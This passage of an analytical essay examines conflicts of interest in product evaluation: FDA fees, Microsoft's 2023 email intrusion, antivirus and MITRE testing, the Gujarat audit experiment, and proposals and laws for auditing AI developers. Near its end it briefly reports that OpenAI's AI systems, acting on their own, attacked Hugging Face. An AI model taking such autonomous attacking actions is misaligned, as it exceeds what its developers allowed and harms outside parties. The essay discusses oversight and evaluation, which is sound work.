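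Some pressure on the FDA has little to do with fees. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, after a senior official overruled the agency's own scientists. According to Forrest and colleagues, the official had cited concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its advisers' recommendation, and a congressional inquiry later found that the agency had worked with the maker more closely than was appropriate. Both cases show that a regulator with the power to reject a drug can be reluctant to do so. But the studies that looked for a link between committee members' financial ties and the FDA's decisions didn't find one.

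The fees are now up for renewal. The current authority expires in September 2027, and the proposed agreement would run until 2032 (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has repeatedly opposed the fees, arguing that they let the industry capture its regulator, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Stakeholder Consultation on Prescription Drug User Fee Reauthorization*. After the November midterm elections, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal, RAPS reported in *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

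## Security companies and the laboratories that test them

Companies can sell most security software without anything like FDA approval. Buyers rely on what vendors tell them and on outside organisations that compare products. Microsoft, a very large company in the industry, makes Windows, Office and a cloud email service and also sells tools to defend them.

### Microsoft's security business

Microsoft (2021) announced that its security business had passed $10 billion in annual revenue, after growing by more than 40% in a year. By 2023 it was bringing in $20 billion a year, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. The latest figure, from *Microsoft at Deutsche Bank’s 2025 Technology Conference* (2025), a transcript with a summary for investors, is "more than $20 billion", or at least 7% of the company's revenue that year.

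Microsoft's accounts for the year to June 2026 divide $331.8 billion of revenue among ten lines, none of them for security. An investment commentary, *Microsoft* (2025), estimates security revenue at about $37 billion without giving a source, and readers cannot check that figure against the accounts. The accounts also do not show how much customers pay to protect Microsoft's own products rather than other companies'.

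Microsoft sells some of this protection through more expensive versions of its office software. The newest, E7, combines an older premium plan with an AI assistant, identity protection and a system for controlling AI agents. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that premium plans had helped raise its revenue per user. It also plans to charge by use for Project Perception, a team of AI agents that simulate attacks, investigate threats and help fix weaknesses. *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception* (Holeček, 2026) presented updates to the project in November.

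When a company sells protection as an extra, each safeguard it adds to the basic product gives customers one less reason to upgrade. Charging by use creates another problem, because a flaw in Windows could bring in fees from customers who use Perception to investigate it. GeekWire reports that some customers think Microsoft has built a huge business on problems it created.

That complaint doesn't show that Microsoft neglects its basic products to sell more protection. With so many customers, the company has a lot to lose from a serious breach, and some of its security tools begin as ways to repair its own software. Microsoft used one AI system to find and fix flaws in Windows before offering the system to selected customers. But the company has to decide which protections to give every customer and which to charge extra for, and in 2023 one of those decisions affected the investigation of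 a major intrusion.

### The 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The most detailed public account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

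Microsoft's email service lets users in with a token, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key from 2016 and used it to sign fake tokens. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it was replacing such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic warning that a key was too old.

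The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. State's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched the log for unusual activity. On 16 June 2023 the rule raised several alerts, and State told Microsoft, which had not detected the theft.

Few of the other victims, if any, had bought the same logs. Microsoft turned them on for victims after the discovery, but it couldn't supply records of the earlier activity because it had never collected them. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but logs it later provided showed access on 6 June. British investigators also had trouble verifying what Microsoft told them because UK victims lacked the premium logs.

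The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recreated part of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. But giving everyone the log would not necessarily have exposed the hackers sooner. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department's detection rule drew on three years of experience and had raised false alarms before. Free logs would probably have helped more with working out what the hackers took than with detecting them.

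The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". It blamed avoidable errors and a corporate culture that gave security too little priority, and it noted that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. That is a different accusation from leaving a product weak in order to sell protection. The log is better evidence of the conflict of interest, because Microsoft had a useful safeguard and withheld it from customers on cheaper plans. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs as standard, at no extra charge.

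The Board also had a possible conflict of interest, because its deputy chair for the review, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. He had since left CrowdStrike. The possible conflict is not a strong reason to doubt the findings, because much of the evidence came from Microsoft, which cooperated fully, and from its customers.

Microsoft was slower to correct the public record. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, and soon afterwards realised that the post was inaccurate. It told the Board in November but corrected the post only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Even then Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Customers could not have discovered the error themselves, because Microsoft held the evidence.

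### What Microsoft changed

In July 2023, about a week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft and CISA announced that customers on standard plans would get the detailed email logs at no extra cost. Microsoft also extended the standard period for keeping audit logs from 90 to 180 days. It could evidently afford to include the logs in cheaper plans, although it made the change under public and government pressure.

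That autumn Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to improve security. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. Vasu Jakkal, a vice president in its security business, told the Deutsche Bank conference that employees' pay now depended partly on security and that the chief executive reviewed progress every two weeks. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to repair old weaknesses. Joyce had served on the Board that criticised the company, which makes the praise more credible. But the number of engineers and the frequency of reviews are measures of effort and don't show how much harder Microsoft is to attack.

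Jakkal also made the case for buying protection from the company that makes the product. The average organisation has more than 40 security tools, she said, and has to make them work together with too few skilled staff. Microsoft sees 84 trillion signals a day from its products and can connect an attack on an email account with one on a laptop. The 2023 intrusion gives her argument some support, because only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and the FBI told the Board that the company's help was critically important.

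The case also shows the risk of relying on one company. Microsoft's mistakes let the hackers in, its monitoring missed them, and its pricing determined which customers could check for intrusions themselves. Jakkal said that security should come "out of box", without customers having to add it separately. That principle is sensible but hard to reconcile with charging more for better protection.

Her talk also included figures that make the danger sound vast, such as 7,000 password attacks a second. That number may well be right, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeed or how many of the successful ones Microsoft's premium tools would have stopped, so buyers need someone other than Microsoft to test that.

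### Counting false alarms

Antivirus software makes the same two kinds of error as an AI filter. It can miss a malicious file or block a harmless one, such as a company's payroll program. Antivirus laboratories have long measured both errors by running each product on separate sets of malicious and clean files.

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, gives each product up to six points for protection, six for its effect on the computer's speed and six for usability, which depends on false alarms. AV-Comparatives, in Austria, publishes the number of false alarms alongside the share of malicious files caught. A product with too many false alarms gets a lower award even if it catches nearly every malicious file. AV-Comparatives also lists the clean programs each product flagged and estimates how many people use them, because blocking a popular program does more harm than blocking an obscure one.

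Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory tests two products on 10,000 malicious files and 100,000 clean ones:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 9,990 | 9,950 |
| Malicious files missed | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Clean files flagged | 60 | 3 |
| False alarm rate | 0.06% | 0.003% |

Product A detects more malicious files than Product B but also raises more false alarms. If an office opens 10,000 clean files for every malicious one, A will raise six false alarms per malicious file and B only 0.3. For each additional malicious file that A catches, the office must handle about 1,400 extra false alarms. Publishing both the detection and false-alarm rates lets each buyer decide whether that is acceptable. A hospital might accept the extra alarms to keep out ransomware, while a small shop might switch the product off.

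Antivirus testing is the closest existing model for testing AI safeguards. A laboratory that tests AI models could publish how often each one answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard does not publish both rates for every model. The laboratory could also list the requests that each model wrongly refused and estimate how often people make them. Deciding which requests are harmless would be harder than sorting files, because a file is usually malicious or clean no matter who opens it.

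The laboratories depend on the companies they test for much of their income. These companies pay to take part in regular tests, commission private ones and use the awards in their advertising. A product manager at the software company ManageEngine said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that AV-Comparatives had certified the company's products "on their first try".

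When security vendors pay laboratories to test their products, the arrangement resembles the issuer-pays model in credit rating. Unlike a rating agency, though, a laboratory that runs every product on the same files can't easily favour one client, because it would have to falsify that client's results. It can still make the whole test too easy, which would please every vendor that wants to advertise a score near 100%. Vendors can also switch to another laboratory.

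### NSS Labs

NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, tried to depend less on vendors. It sold its research to companies that buy security products and said it did not charge vendors to take part in its public comparisons. But vendors did pay it for private tests, and CrowdStrike was one of those clients.

CrowdStrike was unhappy with how NSS ran its private tests and refused to join a public one. NSS got CrowdStrike's product through another company and tested it anyway. In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS from publishing the results at a large industry conference. It argued that NSS had broken their contract, obtained the software improperly and run an incomplete test with important protections turned off. NSS replied that buyers had a right to independent information. A federal judge refused to block publication, and NSS released its report, which rated CrowdStrike poorly.

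The dispute then spread to the rules for testing. In 2018 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and laboratories, adopted a standard under which testers should notify vendors in advance, disclose their methods and let vendors comment on the results. That September NSS sued AMTSO and three antivirus companies, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under competition law. NSS alleged that the vendors had conspired to boycott laboratories that did not follow the standard. It also complained of licence terms that prohibited customers from testing products without the vendor's permission.

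AMTSO answered that its standard was voluntary, that the standard made tests fairer and more transparent, and that NSS was a member of AMTSO. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play" business that feared open testing.

Both sides had a point. Requiring testers to announce their plans gives vendors time to prepare, and letting vendors forbid tests allows them to hide weak products. But a tester working in secret can set up a product wrongly, with nobody to correct the mistake before buyers see the score. AMTSO's rules could fix that problem without giving vendors a veto. The licence terms were harder to defend, because they let a vendor stop a fair test as easily as an unfair one.

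In May 2019 NSS settled with CrowdStrike and withdrew its 2017 results. It acknowledged that its test was incomplete, that it had not properly enabled the product's protections and that the results were inaccurate. This acknowledgement supports CrowdStrike's main technical objection, although NSS may have conceded more than it believed in order to settle. NSS dropped its claims against the other defendants by the end of that year, and the boycott allegation never went to trial.

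NSS closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. Years of litigation with companies it wanted to test probably hurt the laboratory, but there is no evidence that the litigation caused the closure. Buyers were left with one fewer laboratory that sold its findings mainly to them.

### Vendors leave the MITRE evaluations

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs security programmes for the government, has less reason to please vendors than a commercial laboratory does. Each year since 2019 it has picked real groups of attackers, copied their methods and recorded which steps each security product detected. Vendors choose whether to enter. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) shows how quickly they have stopped doing so:

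| Year | Vendors taking part | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | average of 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | average of 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | two-thirds of vendors below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | average of almost 100% |

MITRE copies different attackers each year, so results from different years aren't directly comparable. The mix of vendors also changes. If eight of 20 vendors detect 98% of an attack and the other 12 detect 40%, the average is about 63%. If only the best eight return the next year, the average rises to 98% even if no product has improved. Techzine says that weaker vendors did leave before the 2025 round.

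Some strong performers also withdrew from MITRE's tests. Microsoft left in June 2025, though it had used its results in advertising as recently as December 2024. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three gave much the same reason. Microsoft said it wanted to concentrate on product innovation and its Secure Future Initiative. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted its engineers to work on other priorities, and praised MITRE's past tests. Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its engineering and testing, and noted that it had detected 100% of the techniques in the previous two rounds.

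Given that record, Palo Alto Networks is unlikely to have left because MITRE had embarrassed it. But a company with two perfect scores has much more to lose from a lower score than to gain from a third perfect one. The stated reason could also be true, since preparing for the test takes a lot of staff time. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, from Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, likewise suggests that vendors put their own products first because of market conditions and investment elsewhere.

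Critics had better reasons to object to the test itself. MITRE announces the attackers in advance and lets vendors adjust their products during the evaluation. In 2024 it added a lot of harmless activity to make the test more realistic, and began recording how many alerts each product raised. Some vendors responded by raising alerts about all kinds of harmless activity. A product that raises an alert about everything will detect every attack, but its users will be too busy with false alarms to notice the attacks. MITRE also made some steps depend on earlier ones, so a product could lose marks twice for a single miss. Forrester judged that year's high scores unreliable, according to Techzine.

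Vendors also chose which results to advertise. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft claimed 100% by counting detections differently. SecurityWeek quoted a warning that a vendor boasting of 100% was probably showing only its best results, using unrealistic settings or treating a learning exercise as a contest. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", although his own company took part in 2025 and advertised a perfect score.

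MITRE accepted part of the blame. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team makes the test harder every year and may have gone too far in 2025. An annual forum where vendors helped set the test's goals had also lapsed, and he planned to revive it for the 2026 round.

The forum could catch mistakes such as the double penalties before they affect anyone's score. It could also lead to an easier test, because vendors know that MITRE needs them to return. Techzine expected the next test to be less complex, though it hoped that MITRE would still avoid giving perfect scores. MITRE could guard against this pressure by letting vendors object to the method but not choose the attackers, and by publishing every change they request.

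MITRE could instead buy the products and test them without the vendors' help. That would stop companies from avoiding a test by withdrawing, but the NSS case shows the risk that testers will set up a product incorrectly. AI developers have even more control over outside testers, because most leading models run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can close a tester's account, whereas a laboratory that has bought an antivirus program can keep using it.

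## Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

A security company can drop out of a test it dislikes, and a bond issuer can hire another rating agency. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the pollution regulator stopped more than two hundred factories from choosing their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares these factories with others that still hired their own. This is the best direct test of changing who chooses and pays the auditor, because factories were assigned to the new rules at random and a second team measured the pollution again.

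### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the regulator. Under the old system each plant hired and paid its auditor, though the rules included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

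The safeguards did little good. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and only skimmed them.

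The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked 233 at random for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
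3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not compete for these plants' audits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants still under the old rules. Auditors hired by the plants reported particle levels in boiler smoke above the legal limit in 7% of readings, while the surprise checks found levels above it in 59%. The auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the surprise checks. They also failed to identify some very clean plants, probably because it was cheaper to write down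 a safe number than to measure.

The paper's estimates imply these figures for all pollutants together:

| Rules | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to spot checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors hired by the plants had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new rules removed nearly 70% of that understatement. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

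Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. Much of the average difference also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

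Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found it less than 50% over. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected the regulator to act on them.

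### Which changes made the difference

Every plant under the new rules got all four changes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the spot checks and the accuracy pay. There is weaker evidence on the effect of accuracy pay alone. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But the timing wasn't random, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed.

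Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without spot checks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. If plants still chose their auditors, spot checks would have to outweigh the benefit auditors get from a reputation for leniency.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI evaluator that writes a critical report has a 40% chance of losing its next contract with the developer, worth $500,000 in profit. Honesty then costs the evaluator $200,000 on average. If someone rechecks one report in five and always detects a softened one, the penalty for softening must exceed $1 million to make honesty more profitable. If the developer can't choose its evaluator, the evaluator no longer risks losing a contract by being honest, so a much smaller penalty is enough. But an evaluator with a guaranteed assignment and no risk of a recheck has little reason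 to work carefully.

The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors they checked. Still, a tentative estimate puts the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300.

AI would be a harder case for two reasons. First, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can test a leading AI model in depth, so random assignment would keep sending the same evaluators back to the same developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which is probably true of AI. Second, pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement. Another team could catch a false number by rerunning an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, but that would not show whether the tests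 were the right ones.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Raji and colleagues, who warned that AI audits could repeat other industries' mistakes, proposed a system built around outside auditors who have no contract with the company they audit. Four years later, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a profession of private auditors with access to developers' confidential information. The table compares these two proposals with Gujarat's new rules and three other ways to organise auditing.

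| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant and the regulator | The regulator |
| Outsiders with no contract | The outsiders themselves, with accreditation from a board | Grants or public money | The public | Regulators and courts |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Probably the developer, on standard terms | Probably the developer, until someone finds an alternative | Directors and executives in full, the public in summary, sometimes regulators | The developer, and regulators where they have the power |
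| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, with the developer's cooperation | Taxpayers | The institute and the developer, and the public in part | Mainly the developer |
| Levy on developers | A public body | All developers, at a set rate | The public body, and others if the law says so | A regulator |
| Insurer | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer and the developer | The insurer, by raising its price or refusing cover |

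Raji and colleagues concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI companies to account, and that much depends on the institutions around the audits. They suggested a national system for reporting incidents, which would help auditors decide what to examine, and an oversight board to accredit auditors. This would take the choice of auditor away from the developer, as in Gujarat. But Gujarat's auditors could enter plants and take samples, whereas an outside AI auditor without a legal right of access can test only what any customer can use.

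*Frontier AI Auditing* concentrates on access. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
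- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The levels address a problem that random assignment can't solve. Even an independent auditor will reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it only the safest version of a model. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own tests and findings to expire when the system changes. A developer could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. This would have prevented mistakes like those NSS Labs admitted, without giving the company it tested a veto.

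*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a lenient auditor. It also says others should "urgently" explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The proposed rules are sensible, but Gujarat's old system also had certification, a limit on how long an auditor could serve a plant and the threat of disqualification, and auditors still filed false reports.

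Another proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, is closer to what worked in Gujarat. It would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. This body could provide the spot checks that the old Gujarat system lacked by repeating a random share of each auditor's tests. I would expect much less from it if it only reviewed qualifications and paperwork.

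Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from greater demand for audits, just as a security company can gain from warning about hackers. This interest doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Public evaluators and pooled funding

A public evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on contracts from developers, but it does need early access to their models, and a developer that disliked its reports could cooperate less next time. This pressure is probably milder than the threat of losing a client, because refusing to work with a government institute would attract attention.

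Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI and want AI companies to invest in their countries. If the US government chose Claude's evaluators, for example, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might put them under pressure to treat a justified refusal as a defect. A public evaluator therefore needs some protection from both the developers and the government departments that buy their models.

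A levy on developers could pay for private evaluators without letting developers choose them. At 0.1% of revenue, for example, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would pay $500,000 a year and one with $20 billion would pay $20 million, whatever the evaluators found. A public body would assign the work, much as the US Senate once proposed for credit ratings. Combined with spot checks, this would come closest to the Gujarat package.

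Developers could still gain influence over the evaluators if they negotiated the levy's terms as a group, as drug companies do with the FDA's fees. Bargaining together would be easy because there are only a handful of large developers. A rate fixed in law, with no expiry date, would give them fewer opportunities to negotiate.

### Insurers as auditors

An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits loses money when the developer's models cause harm, so it has a reason to inspect them carefully. It can also act on what it finds by raising the premium or refusing cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments quickly settle which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies, and that they require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from leading developers. Two of its authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI.

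The insurer's interests match the public's only for losses it has to pay. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer bears no more than 5% of a $1 billion disaster. The firm in the opening worked example loosened its filter because it bore that same share of the harm. Insurers also give little attention to harm that nobody can trace to the model, because it produces no claim.

An insurer could make a model too strict with everyday requests. Users rarely sue over an unanswered question, so false refusals cost the insurer almost nothing, while each missed harm could lead to a claim. The insurer can also charge more if developers believe the danger is great. And because developers can switch insurers, an insurer may inspect a large client less thoroughly to keep its business. Gujarat's results support rechecking an insurer's audits as much as anyone else's.

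### US state laws

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither makes a developer hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organisations" by January 2028. The agency must also hold working groups on standards, and the organisations it designates will report every year to the agency and the legislature, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The official summary mentions no common fund or assignment of verifiers, so developers that want an assessment will presumably choose and pay the verifier themselves.

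The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit from then on, which is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Under the rules summarized on CalMatters' *AB 1405* page, auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during an audit, or take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

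That second rule is broad enough to cover an auditor that sells a developer other services. It could also be read to cover an auditor that depends on the developer for its next audit, but regulators probably won't read it that way, because almost nobody could then audit a developer that pays its own auditor. The narrower reading would leave in place the pressure that Duflo and colleagues measured.

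OpenAI supported both California bills, while BSA, a software trade association, opposed them. BSA complained that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. BSA represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but the criticism seems fair. The bill requires the agency to consider verifiers' expertise and whether they can manage conflicts of interest, but it leaves most of the detailed criteria for the agency to write later, and much of the bill's effect on independence will depend on them.

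Illinois went further and became the first state to require outside audits of leading developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. From January 2028, the audit rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over a hundred trillion trillion calculations. Each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on safety plans and disclosure. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

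The ban on financial interests would rule out some of the firms in earlier sections. Scale AI could not audit Meta, which owns nearly half of it, and Promptfoo could not audit OpenAI. It is less clear whether an auditor could also sell data or advice to a developer it audits. This could matter because Indian rating agencies gave higher ratings to firms that bought such services from them.

In other respects, the Illinois system resembles Gujarat's old one. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's work. Banning payment by results removes the crudest form of pressure, but an auditor who displeases the developer can still lose next year's contract. Unlike Gujarat's rules, the Illinois audit rules don't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client. Financial audits may be a better comparison, because the Act requires the lead auditor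 to sign the report and the developer to publish it, which puts the auditor's reputation at stake.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions where it safely can. The officials who could act on a bad report may therefore see less of it than the company does, whereas in Gujarat the regulator received the same report as the plant.

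The Illinois audit also differs from a pollution audit because it checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including the safety plan that the developer wrote for itself. A developer could therefore pass by writing a lenient plan and following it. The audit is still useful because it makes broken promises easier to detect, and the Act separately prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the auditor doesn't have to measure how often the model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

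New York also regulates leading developers but does not require such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's law on leading developers, on which Illinois based much of its Act, does not require one either. A federal law could eventually replace parts of the Illinois Act, but only if it required audits at least roughly as strict. OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor also called for national rules.

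### The European Union

For high-risk uses, the EU's AI Act relies mainly on companies' own assessments of whether their systems meet the rules. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* calls for independent audits instead, arguing that self-assessment limits public oversight. The think tank interface makes the same case for general-purpose models. It points out that EU law already requires outside assessment of ordinary products such as syringes and boilers, and yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms. But the platforms pay for their own audits, so following that example would not remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its auditor.

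Europe's stronger tool is evaluation by a public body. The AI Act lets the European Commission test general-purpose models itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw a model if it finds a serious risk. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, commented on draft rules for these tests. The draft would give the Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on, and every level of access the provider gives its own staff. Under such rules, the Commission would choose the evaluator, see the evidence and be able to act on it. Unlike the UK institute, it would not need the provider's goodwill.

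To use its legal access, however, the Commission would need enough specialists to test models that change every few months, and developers can pay those specialists far more.

### Mandates that could make things worse

An audit requirement can do harm if it reassures people without checking anything important. A few days after California's laws passed, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

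A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI tools used in hiring, but the Center says it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers can comply with such a law even if the audits don't examine most of what worries job applicants.

The Illinois Act is narrow in a different way. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such risks are a reasonable priority for a first law, but the definition leaves out over-refusal and most of the harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI, because those harms each involved one person. If passing this audit became the main public sign of a safe model, developers would have a reason to neglect over-refusal and harms to individuals.

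Loose language makes this more likely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) notes that people use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, although these can have quite different goals. A developer might truthfully say it had passed an independent audit even if the auditor had checked only its paperwork. The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* would help, and so would AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for what counts as independent.

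An early version of SB 813 shows how an audit law could end up protecting companies. It would have let private organisations certify AI models. According to CalMatters, if someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, much as bond issuers wanted a rating just above the investment-grade line. Certification would also have reduced developers' share of the cost of any harm, and so their reason to be careful. Legislators removed the presumption before the bill passed.

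## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028. Until then, outsiders generally need an American developer's permission to examine it from the inside. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and several competitors promised to admit embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, though on narrower terms than it had promised.

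### The September pledges

The promises came after OpenAI's AI systems, acting on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer may use a model internally long before selling it, and the danger also depends on how well the developer monitors the model. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive their developers and would get more work if companies accepted this argument, but the Hugging Face incident supports it.

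In September the leaders of the main AI companies called for controls on the pace of development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

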